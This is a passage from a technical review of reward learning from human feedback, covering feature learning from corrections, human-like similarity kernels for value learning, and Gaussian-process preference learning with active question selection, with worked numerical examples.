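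When the robot was missing only one feature and an expert gave the corrections that set the weights, features taught by the inexperienced users still produced better rewards than the expert's demonstrations. That advantage disappeared when the robot had to build the whole reward from the users' features. The comparison was unfavorable to FERL, because the users taught with a mouse in a simulator while the expert demonstrated on a real arm. But it suggests that errors in several taught features can add up.

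### A missing feature or a badly learned one

A robot may also fail to recognise a feature it has already learned. Suppose it learned to avoid a laptop that always stood in the same place. If somebody moves the laptop, the learned feature may still penalise the old position. The robot then assigns low confidence to a push near the new position, and under FERL it would ask the person to teach a new feature. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) warns that the feature list could keep growing in this way and lead to more accidental correlations.

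Their robot first checks whether an old feature would explain the push if the laptop had not moved. To do this, it shifts both the original path and the corrected path back by the distance the laptop moved, then calculates the confidence again. If an old feature now explains the push, the robot moves that feature to the laptop's new position. If none does, it asks for data about a new one.

In the simulated example, the arm passed near the laptop's new position and a person pushed the arm away. The robot's laptop and vase features were zero on both the original and corrected paths, so neither could explain the push. After the shift, the laptop feature was 20.13 on the original path and 18.6 on the corrected one, while the vase feature was still zero on both. The robot correctly concluded that the laptop feature should have moved with the laptop.

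This example illustrates the method but gives little evidence of how often it works. Lourenço and colleagues report no user study, and they assume that each correction concerns one feature. They leave to later work the case where the robot learned a feature incorrectly because it had too little data.

### What each remedy asks of people

| Remedy | What the person does | What else the robot needs |
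|---|---|---|
| One-at-a-time update | Corrects each wrong feature with its own push | A sensible scale for every feature |
| Scaling by confidence | Nothing extra, but the robot does not learn the missing preference | Trial corrections to calibrate the test |
| Moving a feature with its object | Pushes the arm near the object's new position | A record of where the object was before |
| Feature traces | Guides the arm about four to ten times for a simple feature, and more for a complex one | Inputs that contain the missing information |

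It makes sense to try the remedies that take less effort first, since a false alarm could make someone provide ten traces for a feature the robot already has. The designer has to set a confidence threshold that is high enough to keep the robot from attributing corrections to the wrong feature, but not so high that it leads to unnecessary teaching.

More recent methods aim to make the feature easier to identify. Ngui and colleagues' scene edits, for example, leave the cup's height and tilt unchanged. Language may make this easier still. Merker and colleagues' robot names the feature it is unsure about, while Hwang and colleagues' *Masked IRL* uses a language model to infer from a person's instruction which parts of the state matter.

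When a push could be about several features, a person could clarify which one they meant in seconds by saying something like "keep it away from the laptop". The robot would still have to connect those words to something it can measure.

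## Choosing which situations count as similar

The robot arms in the last two sections compared situations by measured features, such as the height of a cup. Many situations that people care about have no obvious measurements. Suppose a person tells a household assistant that stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper is wrong. To predict whether the person would also object to refusing to pay a taxi driver, the assistant needs an estimate of how similar the two actions are. A designer can ask people or a language model to rate the similarity, without listing any features. The ratings can serve as a kernel, because the prediction formula needs only one number for each pair of situations.

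In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested how much the source of those similarity judgements matters. They call the agreement between a learner's similarity judgements and people's "representational alignment", and measure it with a Spearman correlation, which compares how the two rank the pairs from least to most similar.

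### Fifty actions and twenty kernels

Wynn and colleagues adapted 50 short descriptions of actions from ETHICS, a dataset of moral scenarios. Twenty people scored the morality of each action from 0 to 100, and each action's average score was the reward the learner had to discover. Another 200 people rated how similar pairs of actions were, with more than 20 ratings for each of the 1,225 pairs.

The researchers then built 20 kernels. Sixteen came from embedding models, which turn each text into a list of numbers. The distance between two lists indicates how different the texts are. The other four came from GPT models that rated how related each pair was. None agreed closely with people. Alignment ranged from 0.06 to 0.40, and GPT-4 had the highest.

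Each learner went through two phases. In the personalisation phase, it could take only 25 of the 50 actions. At each of 1,000 steps, it was offered ten of these 25, chose one using its current predictions, and received that action's score plus random noise. In the generalisation phase, it chose among the other 25 actions and received no more feedback, so it depended entirely on the kernel. Any action that scored below 50 counted as bad. The researchers ran the experiment 100 times for each kernel.

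The paper counts bad actions in the first phase as well as the second because a system that learns from a person can do harm while it learns. In its example, a robot that is penalized for stealing candy should then avoid other harmful actions without having to try each one.

### Two corrections and one new action

To predict what a poor kernel would do, Wynn and colleagues worked through a case with two labelled actions and one new one. The labelled actions have labels y₀ and y₁ and similarity c_p to each other, and each has similarity c_g to the new action. The labels have no noise, and σ², which earlier stood for label noise, here stands for an action's similarity to itself.

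The Gaussian process prediction multiplies the similarities to the new action by the inverse of the table of similarities among the old ones. For a two-by-two table, the inverse has σ² on the diagonal and −c_p off it, all divided by σ⁴ − c_p². Each label therefore gets the weight

c_g(σ² − c_p) / (σ⁴ − c_p²)

The denominator equals (σ² − c_p)(σ² + c_p), so the first factor cancels and the prediction is

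c_g(y₀ + y₁) / (σ² + c_p)

Suppose the person has scored both old actions −1, with σ² = 1 and c_p = 0.5. A new action with a similarity of 0.6 gets a value of −0.8, and one with a similarity of 0.2 gets −0.27. If the assistant avoids any action valued below −0.5, it avoids the first new action and may take the second.

The next table starts from the first of these cases and adds the same error to each kind of similarity.

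| Learner's mistake | c_g | c_p | Predicted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.80 |
| Similarity to the new action is 0.2 too low | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.53 |
| Similarity between the old actions is 0.2 too high | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.71 |

The similarity between the old actions only determines how much the two labels repeat each other. The prediction is −0.6 if the old actions are nearly identical, because the second label adds nothing, and −1.2 if they are unrelated, because both labels count in full. The similarity to the new action determines whether the labels apply to it at all, and an error in it can bring the prediction to zero. Wynn and colleagues reach the same conclusion for any number of examples, provided all the old actions are equally similar to each other and to the new ones.

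The order can reverse when the labels disagree. Suppose the person scores one old action −1 and the other +1, and the new action has a similarity of 0.1 to the first and 0.7 to the second. The prediction is then (0.7 − 0.1) / (1 − c_p), where c_p is the similarity between the two old actions. This is 1.2 when c_p = 0.5. Raising c_p by 0.1 raises the prediction by 0.3, while raising the 0.7 by 0.1 raises it by only 0.2. When two similar actions get opposite labels, the learner infers that some small difference between them matters a great deal, so it needs an accurate measure of that difference.

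### Results for morality and nine other values

Wynn and colleagues first checked the theory with invented morality scores. In more than 2,300 runs, they took a kernel that matched the scores perfectly and corrupted it by varying amounts. The correlation between the kernel's alignment with the scores and the average reward was between 0.65 and 0.75 for three kinds of learner. Below a certain level of alignment, a learner that used the kernel did worse than one that ignored similarity and tried the actions separately.

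In the main experiment, people scored the same 50 actions on nine more values. The table shows how alignment correlated with performance on the 25 actions that received no feedback. If human-like similarity helps, the correlation should be positive for reward and negative for bad actions. The last column measures alignment using only the 625 pairs that match an action that received feedback with one that did not.

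| Value | Average reward | Bad actions | Average reward, old–new pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.63 | −0.69 | 0.77 |
| Integrity | 0.61 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| Loyalty | 0.60 | −0.56 | 0.75 |
| Social status | 0.55 | −0.66 | 0.73 |
| Compassion | 0.53 | −0.56 | 0.69 |
| Popularity | 0.45 | −0.58 | 0.62 |
| Honesty | 0.41 | −0.29 | 0.60 |
| Fairness | 0.35 | −0.34 | 0.57 |
| Enjoyability | 0.23 | −0.22 | 0.50 |
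| Difficulty | −0.24 | 0.22 | −0.06 |

For every value except difficulty, the old–new pairs predicted performance better than the full set did. They also did better than the pairs among old actions, which gave a correlation of only 0.50 for morality. This fits the two-example calculation. A designer who can collect only a few similarity ratings should use most of them on pairs of one corrected and one uncorrected situation.

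The exception was learning which actions are hard, where better-aligned learners explored somewhat more safely but generalised no better. Wynn and colleagues suspect that how hard an action is varies too much from person to person for a measure of similarity averaged over many people to be useful.

The benefit was smaller in the personalisation phase, where the correlation with reward was 0.36 for morality and as low as 0.08 for honesty. For four values, including morality, better-aligned learners took slightly more bad actions. According to Wynn and colleagues, these were mostly actions that scored just under 50, and the same learners took far fewer of the very worst ones. The count of bad actions doesn't show this difference because it treats every score below 50 the same.

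The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers report p-values below 0.0001 for almost all these correlations, but with 20 kernels, a correlation of 0.63 has a p-value of about 0.003. They presumably counted repeated runs of the same kernel as separate data points. The correlations may also reflect other differences between the kernels, since a better language model may be both more human-like and more useful. In a further test that helps with this problem, the researchers gradually blended human similarity judgements into each model's own, and every model's performance improved.

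In a control experiment, the reward was the number of characters in the action's description, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. A second kernel treated two actions as similar if their descriptions had similar lengths.

| Reward | Kernel | Average reward, personalisation | Average reward, generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Human | 70.2 | 48.3 |
| Length | Length | 80.4 | 44.3 |
| Morality | Human | 80.0 | 71.3 |
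| Morality | Length | 44.1 | 51.6 |

The length kernel was better than the human kernel for learning about length, but only in the personalisation phase. On new actions, it did slightly worse than the human kernel even when length was the reward. Wynn and colleagues attribute this to a few unlucky divisions of the 50 actions and say that the length kernel usually does at least as well. With morality as the reward, the system took 594 bad actions in 1,000 steps using the length kernel, compared with 38 using the human kernel. So human similarity is not the best choice for every reward, and a kernel that suits one reward can be harmful for another.

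Chat models hardly needed the feedback to avoid bad actions. When the researchers gave nine models the list of past actions and rewards as text, most took fewer than one bad action on average, and alignment correlated only weakly with reward (0.1). The models' developers had already trained them on human moral judgements, so the researchers could not tell from this task how the models would learn a value that was new to them.

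### How people extend what they learn

In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed a universal law of generalisation. If people learn that one thing has some property, their willingness to assume the same of another falls roughly exponentially with the psychological distance between the two. Researchers estimate this distance from people's judgements or confusions. Shepard reasoned that a property covers some region of psychological space, and that the learner does not know how far the region extends. The resulting exponential curve has the same formula as the Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2, the roughest of the kernels discussed earlier.

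Most of the evidence for the law came from small sets of simple stimuli, such as colours and Morse code signals. In *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023) tested it on photographs of animals, fruits and vegetables, using 605,019 judgements. Some people rated how similar two pictures were. Others judged how likely the second animal was to have an enzyme the first had. An exponential curve fitted the data very well, with an average correlation of 0.96 after correcting for noise in the ratings.

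When people see several examples, they narrow their guess about the rule behind them. Suppose an assistant has been corrected for three thefts. The rule could be "no stealing", which covers 5 of its possible actions, or "nothing unfair", which covers 20. If the person correcting it picked the examples at random from whatever the rule forbids, the narrower rule makes each example four times as likely, and all three together 64 times as likely. Psychologists call this the size principle. *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* (Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) reports support for it in a wide range of datasets.

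A Gaussian process with a fixed kernel does the opposite, spreading disapproval further beyond theft as examples of theft accumulate. With c_p = 0.5 as before, an action with a similarity of 0.2 to each theft gets a value of −0.20 after one correction, −0.27 after two and −0.30 after three. A person might expect the extra examples to confine the disapproval to theft. Which response is better depends on how the examples arose. The size principle assumes that a teacher chose them to illustrate a rule, but many corrections are made wherever the system went wrong.

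Psychologists have also studied how people learn a relationship between two quantities, such as how spicy a dish is and how much they enjoy it. *Unifying Principles of Generalization* (Wu, Meder and Schulz, 2024) describes a long dispute between two accounts of this learning. In one, people fit a simple rule such as a straight line, and in the other they compare each new case with similar old ones. Rules explain why people extend trends beyond the data, usually in a straight line, and similarity explains why they can learn almost any curve between known points. Gaussian processes can account for both patterns if the kernel includes a linear part. Gaussian processes also describe people's choices well in experiments where similar options give similar rewards, a task closer to learning values.

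In *The Human Kernel*, Wilson, Dann and colleagues (2015) estimated kernels from people's predictions. Twenty people saw part of a curve and drew how it would continue, for several curves in a row. Their predictions implied that the correlation between points falls more slowly with distance than it does under a squared-exponential kernel. People adjusted as they saw more curves, but they still overestimated these long-range correlations on the last curve. In another test, 40 people were asked to extend a sawtooth and a staircase. Some continued the pattern, whereas a standard Gaussian process's predictions soon returned to its prior mean. Others drew something quite different, so there may be no single human kernel.

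A newer approach is to learn the prior from examples of realistic problems. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) describes a model trained on problems that a language model wrote. In one test, people had drawn the curve they thought lay behind each of 24 scatter plots. The model predicted their drawings better than a comparison model did, both between the data points and beyond them.

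### What people expect a system to have learned

A person decides where to give the next correction partly by guessing what the system learned from the last one. If they assume that a lesson about stealing also covers taxi fares, they will not teach the system about fares separately. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied similar guesses, about ability rather than values, in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks.

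For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their minds. BERT, a small language model trained on the earlier judgements, predicted which pairs would change people's minds with an AUC of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It also predicted that people would revise their expectations more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%).

These expectations were often mistaken. After Llama-2 70B correctly tracked players who swapped positions in a football match, people expected it to solve a nearly identical problem, but it got that one wrong. Vafa and colleagues compared eight models on how well their results matched people's expectations. GPT-4 came first when right and wrong answers counted equally. It came last when mistakes were heavily penalized, although its score of 0.379 was close to the best model's 0.392. The models are old,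 but the problem may well apply to corrections too. If a system applies lessons more narrowly than its user expects, the user will leave some situations uncovered without noticing.

### Whether to copy the person's similarity

The main argument for copying a person's sense of which situations are similar is that they use it to choose and explain their corrections, so a learner that shares it can learn more from each one. The person can also more easily foresee what such a learner will do. The results for nine of the ten values support this.

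However, the theory behind those results cannot settle the question. The two-example calculation measures error as the difference from what a learner with the person's own kernel would predict, so it assumes that the person's kernel is right. A different prediction would count as wrong even if the person agreed with it on seeing the new case.

There is also good reason to doubt that a system should copy overall similarity. Wu and colleagues review an old objection that any two things are alike in countless ways, so a similarity rating means little until someone says in what respect. For fruit, colour matters in an orchard and country of origin matters at customs. Two of the 50 actions are to stop bringing wine to the house of a friend who is a recovering alcoholic, and to refuse a brother a birthday present because he ate the last candy bar. Both withhold something from someone close, so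 a person might call them similar, yet one is considerate and the other petty. The survey asked only how similar the actions were, and the same answers were used for all ten values.

Similarity ratings do not reliably predict how people themselves generalise. Marjieh and colleagues found that these ratings correlated with judgements about the shared enzyme at 0.71 for animals, 0.55 for fruits and only 0.36 for vegetables. People also seem to change what they count as similar depending on the subject, and *Learning How to Generalize* gives a mathematical account of how they learn which properties matter in a new domain.

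A system that copies people's judgments of similarity also copies their mistakes. Thalmann and Schulz (2025) review experiments in which people relied on simple rules that did not fit the categories they were learning, and in which they struggled to ignore a property that no longer mattered. People also differ in which properties they consider relevant, so an average of their judgments may match nobody's.

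A more suitable target would be how the person generalises the value in question. The designer could ask "If the first action is unfair, how likely is it that the second is unfair too?", much as Marjieh's team asked about enzymes. The drawback is that, with 20 ratings for each pair, covering all ten values would take 245,000 ratings instead of 24,500. When that is too many to collect, overall similarity is a reasonable starting point, as long as somebody checks it against the person's verdicts on a few new cases.

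### Learning the similarity from many people

A designer can avoid asking about similarity by inferring it from many people's choices. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, do this for language models, using data in which each person picks the better of two answers. They write person h's reward for an answer y to a prompt x as

r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y)

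The function φ is a neural network that turns an answer into a list of features. It is the same for everyone, but each person has their own weights w_h. The system learns both from many raters' choices. For a new person, it keeps φ fixed and fits only the weights, which is an ordinary logistic regression.

Learning features from earlier raters amounts to learning a kernel. If a new person's weights have independent normal priors with variance 1, the covariance between their rewards for two answers is the dot product φ · φ′ of the answers' feature vectors. Two answers count as similar if they have similar values on the properties that earlier raters valued differently.

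Barreto and colleagues also work out how many raters such a system needs. With m raters who each rank n pairs, the main term in their bound on the gap between training error and true error is proportional to

√((W/n + B) / m)

where W is how much the error varies within one rater's rankings and B is how much it varies between raters. More rankings per person reduce only the first part, so with a fixed group of raters some of the error never goes away. If W and B both equal 1, then 10,000 rankings from 100 people give a value of 0.10, while one ranking each from 10,000 people gives 0.014.

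One test of the method used simulated raters who each liked or disliked 13 properties of an answer, such as its length or its number of adverbs. The system learned its own features from the raters' choices alone. After ten rankings from a new rater, a version with 32 features correctly predicted about 70% of that rater's other choices. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given the same ten rankings in their prompts, did no better than chance, though newer models might do better.

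The most informative comparison was with a reward model trained on everyone's choices without recording who made them. Fitting its last layer to the new rater's ten rankings brought no improvement. This makes sense if half the raters like long answers and half dislike them. Their preferences then cancel out, so training on the combined choices does little to make the model represent length, and refitting the last layer can't recover it.

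These simulated raters suit the method because their preferences are weighted sums of shared features, as the method assumes. A more realistic test replaced the raters with existing reward models and used each in turn as the new person. After 50 rankings, the method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. Barreto and colleagues did not test it on individual people.

The shared features are still a prior, now set by the people who took part in the training. Ten rankings cannot determine 32 weights, so the result depends partly on the fitting procedure. If a new person cares about something that never affected the earlier raters' choices, the features may not include it, which causes the same mistakes as a feature missing from a robot arm's model.

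## Learning from comparisons and choosing the next question

People often struggle to rate an option with a number, but they can usually say which of two options they prefer. Ryzhov (2026), in *Fully sequential Gaussian process regression for preference learning*, gives the example of hearing aids and prosthetic limbs, whose users try two settings and report which works better. Each answer provides at most one bit of information, so the system has to choose its questions well. The prior affects both which questions it chooses and what it learns from the answers.

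### The Bradley–Terry model

Most reward learning from comparisons uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If two options have rewards r(A) and r(B), the probability that the person picks A is

P(A over B) = exp(βr(A)) / (exp(βr(A)) + exp(βr(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

As in the confidence test for pushes, β measures how consistently the person chooses. With β = 1, the person picks A 50% of the time if the rewards are equal, 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and 95% if it is higher by 3. The learner looks for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable.

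The choices do not always determine how much better A is. If the person picks A every time, a wider reward gap between A and the alternative always makes those choices more probable, so only the prior keeps the estimated gap finite. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the scale of the rewards depends on how consistent the designer assumes the person to be.

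### What one comparison changes

In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023) model the reward function f as a Gaussian process and fit it to comparisons. They assume the person picks A over B if f(A) − f(B) plus a normally distributed error is positive, which is similar to the Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose the prior mean is zero and the person picks A. Let D be the difference f(A) − f(B) plus the error. The new prediction for any state x follows in three steps:

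1. The covariance between f(x) and D is k(x, A) − k(x, B).
2. If the learner knew D exactly, the usual prediction formula would give x the value (k(x, A) − k(x, B)) × D / Var(D).
3. The learner knows only that D is positive, so it replaces D with its average over positive values, which is √(2/π) times its standard deviation.

The prediction is therefore c × (k(x, A) − k(x, B)), where c is the same for every state. With a squared-exponential kernel of variance 1, c = √(2/π) / √(2 − 2k(A, B) + σ²), where σ² is the variance of the error.

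Suppose x is a position on a table, A is at 0, B is at 2 and the length scale is 1. The last column uses an error variance of 0.25, which makes c equal to 0.57.

| State | k(x, A) | k(x, B) | Change in units of c | Predicted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = −1 | 0.607 | 0.011 | +0.595 | +0.34 |
| x = 0 (A) | 1 | 0.135 | +0.865 | +0.49 |
| x = 1 | 0.607 | 0.607 | 0 | 0 |
| x = 2 (B) | 0.135 | 1 | −0.865 | −0.49 |
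| x = 3 | 0.011 | 0.607 | −0.595 | −0.34 |

The learner now estimates a higher value for the position at −1 than for the one at 3, although the person has seen neither. The position at 1 is equally similar to both options, so its estimated value stays at zero and the learner's uncertainty about it doesn't change.

After the first answer, the size of the change also depends on what the learner expected. If it already favoured A by one standard deviation of D, the factor √(2/π), or 0.80, becomes 0.29 when the person picks A and 1.53 when they pick B. A surprising answer also reduces the uncertainty more than an expected one does, whereas a score reduces it by the same amount whether or not it is surprising.

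The exact distribution after a comparison is not normal, so the learner has to approximate it. Bıyık and colleagues find the most probable rewards given all the answers so far and fit a normal distribution around them. Ryzhov uses a faster method that computes the mean and covariance after each answer and uses them to define the Gaussian process for the next. Errors in each approximation carry over to the next, and they tend to grow when the two options are far apart. Ryzhov's system therefore sometimes replaces a planned question with one about two closer points on the line between the options.

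Another approach is to define a kernel on questions instead of states. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) uses a "dueling kernel", which gives the covariance between two differences in reward. For the questions "A or B?" and "C or D?" it equals

k(A, C) − k(A, D) − k(B, C) + k(B, D)

In the table example, the answer to "0 or 2?" is strongly related to the answer to "−1 or 3?", with a covariance of 1.19, and almost unrelated to the answer to "1 or 9?".

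Comparisons contain less information than scores, and Ryzhov's results show roughly how much this slows learning. With a Matérn kernel whose ν is 1.5 times the number of features, his bound on the gap between the chosen option and the best one shrinks like n^(−1/4) after n comparisons. The best rate for scores is about n^(−3/8). Halving the bound takes 16 times as many comparisons, or about 6 times as many scores. A better method might narrow this difference.

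### What comparisons never settle

Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the differences unchanged, so no number of comparisons can determine the overall level. Someone who dislikes both positions in the example, but dislikes A slightly less, gives the same answer as someone who likes both and slightly prefers A. The learner gives A a positive value and B a negative one only because its prior mean is zero.

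This matters when the robot has an option that the person never compared with the others, such as not moving the cup at all. If the learner has a separate default value for doing nothing, the comparisons cannot show whether moving the cup is better than doing nothing. The person has to compare "do nothing" with at least one of the other options.

The overall level of the reward also matters when the robot's paths differ in length. Suppose the person compares only clips of 50 steps, and the learner adds up a reward for each step. Adding 1 to every step's reward raises both clips' totals by 50, so the predicted answers stay the same. But when the robot later chooses between a route of 50 steps and one of 80, the same change adds 30 more to the longer route's total. The robot may therefore take a longer or shorter route for reasons unrelated to the person's choices.

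Comparisons made only within separate groups of options do not determine how the groups compare with each other. If a person compares ways of carrying coffee only with each other, and ways of carrying knives only with each other, their answers do not show whether the best way to carry a knife is better than the worst way to carry coffee. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) measures how well the comparisons connect the options, using an eigenvalue that is zero when the options fall into unconnected groups like these. A kernel can still link the groups, but that link comes from the prior rather than from the comparisons.

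Bıyık and colleagues fix the level of the reward function by setting the reward of one arbitrary reference option to zero. They say this introduces no assumption, because adding a constant to a reward function does not change the preferences it describes. But with their kernel, it also makes the learner more certain about the rewards of options near the reference, so the choice of reference slightly affects which questions seem worth asking. With a length scale of 1, the prior variance of the difference in reward between two options a distance of 2 apart is normally 1.73, but it is 0.98 if one of them is the reference.

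### Choosing the most informative question

Bıyık and colleagues choose the question with the highest expected information gain:

H(answer) − average over f of H(answer | f)

Here H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is high when the learner cannot predict the answer. The second is low when the person would find the question easy, whatever their reward function. A good question therefore has an answer that the person can give confidently but that the learner cannot predict.

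With the same kernel and error variance as before, and no answers yet, the gain depends on how far apart the two options are:

| Distance between options | Expected information |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits |
| 0.1 | 0.02 bits |
| 1 | 0.49 bits |
| 2 | 0.63 bits |
| 4 | 0.65 bits |

Two nearby options probably have similar rewards, so the person's answer would be mostly noise. Beyond a distance of about 2, moving the options further apart adds little information.

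Bıyık and colleagues tested this rule in three simulations: a car in traffic, a robot that hits a falling capsule into baskets, and a swimming robot. The simulated person's reward was either linear or quadratic in the features. When it was quadratic, the Gaussian process predicted the person's choices better than a linear model that also chose its own questions. When it was linear, the linear model learned faster. The Gaussian process caught up in the car task, which had four features, and the capsule task, which had two, but it was still behind after 200 questions in the swimming task, which had ten.

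Choosing questions by information gain also beat choosing them at random in all three tasks, but the advantage depended on the test set. Most of the recorded movements were dull, with the car edging back and forth or the robot missing the capsule, so the researchers tested on a varied selection. They note that including more of the dull movements could make random questions look just as good, or even better.

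If the robot only needs to find the best behaviour, it can ask fewer questions by always including its current favourite as one of the two options. This restriction produced good behaviour sooner in the driving and swimming tasks. In the driving task, though, the unrestricted rule did better in the end, possibly because the restricted rule neglected behaviours that the robot wrongly rated as poor. The restricted rule chose a question in 0.12 seconds, while the full search took over 80 seconds, which is a long time for a person to wait.

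### The mini-golf study

Ten people then taught a real robot arm to play a version of mini-golf. Each person gave eight targets different scores from 2 to 9. The robot was not given the scores or the targets' locations, and could vary only the speed and angle of its shot. For each method, people answered 15 questions, and five more random questions tested its predictions. Each person then rated the shot each method predicted would be best.

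| Method | Correct predictions | Rating of final shot (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear reward, chosen questions | 62% | 3.4 |

The first method was significantly better than each of the others on both measures (p < 0.05), although the accuracy figures come from only 50 test answers. Both Gaussian process methods used the same kind of prior, so the difference between them shows the benefit of choosing questions well.

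The linear model could not represent a preference for a target in the middle, because a linear reward is always highest at the edge of the allowed range. Its questions were also mostly about shots near the edges, where its assumptions placed the best ones. The lack of answers about the middle may have made its predictions worse, but the study did not include a linear model with random questions, which would have tested this.

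### How a wrong prior can hide its own errors

In the table of expected information, the learner with a length scale of 1 expected only 0.02 bits from a question about two positions 0.1 apart. Suppose the person's values change over that distance because one position is just over the edge of a laptop and the other is beside it. A learner with a length scale of 0.1 would expect 0.49 bits from the same question, more than 25 times as much. The learner with a length scale of 1 is unlikely to ask the question, even though it would benefit most from the answer.

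A missing feature has an even stronger effect. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question about two options with identical features has an information gain of zero. They present this as an advantage, since it stops the robot from asking people to compare a movement with itself. But if the robot has no feature for consent, borrowing a drill with permission and borrowing it without permission look identical, so the robot will never ask people to compare them, even though that question would reveal the missing feature.

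Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, explain that a wrong model does double damage in active learning, because the learner uses it both to interpret the data and to choose them. Let f* be the true function, f̄ the best approximation that the model can represent, and f̂ the function it has learned. The squared error at any state is

(f̂ − f*)² = (f̄ − f*)² + (f̂ − f̄)² + 2(f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄)

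No question can reduce the first term, because the model cannot represent anything closer to the truth than f̄. The second term is the error from limited data. The last term increases the total when the learned function misses f̄ in the same direction as f̄ misses the truth, and reduces it when the two errors partly cancel.

Expected information gain doesn't account for this last term or for whether the chosen questions resemble the situations the system will face later. Tang and colleagues add a term for each to their selection rule, which did better in their experiments than choosing by information gain alone.

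More direct evidence about length scales comes from Bayesian optimisation, where a Gaussian process guides the search for the highest value of an unknown function. *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters* (2019) shows a search with the wrong settings getting stuck on a lower peak. Estimating the length scale from the data may not help. In an example from *Theoretical Analysis of Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Gaussian Process Hyper-Parameters* (2014), a learner that did this became overconfident and failed to find a narrow peak within 60 measurements unless it landed there by chance. These searches used numerical scores, but a learner that asks for comparisons relies on its kernel in the same way.

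The 2019 paper's remedy is to shorten the length scale gradually, so the learner searches places it would otherwise skip. *Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Hyperparameters* (2024) objects that this method never returns to a longer length scale, even if the longer one was right. The 2024 paper instead runs several searches with different length scales and gradually adds shorter ones.

Assuming that people's answers are noisier also helps, according to *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022). A designer could also set aside some questions for pairs drawn at random from the situations the robot will meet. Random selection is useful because it will include some pairs that the learner would rate as uninformative.

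### How many questions a kernel needs

In *Reward Learning as Doubly Nonparametric Bandits*, Bhatia, Guo and Steinhardt (2023) worked out how the prior affects the number of questions a system needs. Their learner chooses all its questions in advance, asks a person for noisy scores of whole behaviours, and fits a reward function by kernel ridge regression.

Bhatia and colleagues' method breaks a kernel down into independent patterns, which for a smooth kernel usually run from broad trends to fine detail. Each pattern has an eigenvalue. In their analysis, a large eigenvalue means that the pattern can make a big difference to the reward of some behaviour available to the robot. The best plan they found is to ask only about the J patterns with the largest eigenvalues, and to divide the n questions equally among them. Asking about more patterns captures finer detail, but leaves fewer questions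 for each pattern to average out the noise.

If the jth eigenvalue falls as j^(−b), they set J to n^(1/(b+2)). Their bound on the reward lost by acting on the learned function then shrinks as n^(−b/(2(b+2))). The table ignores constant factors.

| Decay rate b | Patterns covered by 256 questions | Increase in questions needed to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 64 times |
| 2 | 4 | 16 times |
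| 6 | 2 | 6 times |

The eigenvalues of a smoother kernel fall faster, so the learner needs fewer questions. Adding features makes them fall more slowly, so the learner needs more. For a Matérn kernel with d features, the eigenvalues fall as a power law with exponent 1 + 2ν/d. With ν = 3/2, the exponent is 4 for one feature but only 1.3 for ten.

The bound shrinks faster, like n^(−b/(b+2)), if the robot can choose any behaviour up to a fixed size. In a simulation of this case with b = 0.75, the loss shrank like n^(−0.28), close to the predicted n^(−0.27).

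These savings depend on the kernel being right. With b = 6, the learner asks 128 questions about each of two patterns and none about the third. If the person cares about the third pattern more than the kernel implies, the answers will not show it. The results also assume numerical scores, so they do not directly give the number of comparisons a system needs.

### Active questions for neural networks

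Information gain is harder to compute for a neural network, because the learner needs many plausible versions of the network to see where their predictions differ. A common solution is to train an ensemble of networks, which is slow. Zhou and Bıyık (2026) propose a faster method, PreferenceEKF, in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*.

The method first trains one network on eight answered comparisons and records how its weights change. From this record it extracts 200 directions in which the weights can move together. The network has over 4,000 weights, but from then on the method adjusts only 200 numbers, one for the distance moved along each direction. It keeps a normal distribution over these numbers and updates it after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, which approximates the Bradley–Terry formula as linear. It then draws 100 networks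 from the distribution and uses them to find the question with the highest information gain.

Zhou and Bıyık tested PreferenceEKF on 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 questions each and simulated answers that were sometimes wrong. PreferenceEKF predicted preferences significantly better than ensembles and two other methods (p < 0.001) and ran about five times as fast as ensembles. A method that samples many versions of the network's last layer predicted about equally well but took over 40 times as long.

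Choosing the questions contributed little to this result. PreferenceEKF did only slightly better with chosen questions than with random ones, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.077). Ensembles gained much more from choosing their questions (p < 0.001), but still did worse than PreferenceEKF. In these tasks, how the learner represented its uncertainty mattered more than which questions it asked. The advantage largely disappeared when Zhou and Bıyık trained the simulated robots on the learned rewards. The robots performed similarly whichever method had chosen the questions.

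The prior is less visible here than in a kernel, but it still has a large effect. Zhou and Bıyık found that PreferenceEKF overfitted if the initial distribution was too wide and barely learned if it was too narrow. The 200 directions also stay fixed, so the learner cannot reach a reward function that requires moving the weights in other directions, however many answers it gets. Zhou and Bıyık say it is unclear whether the method will work for reward models as large as those used with language models.

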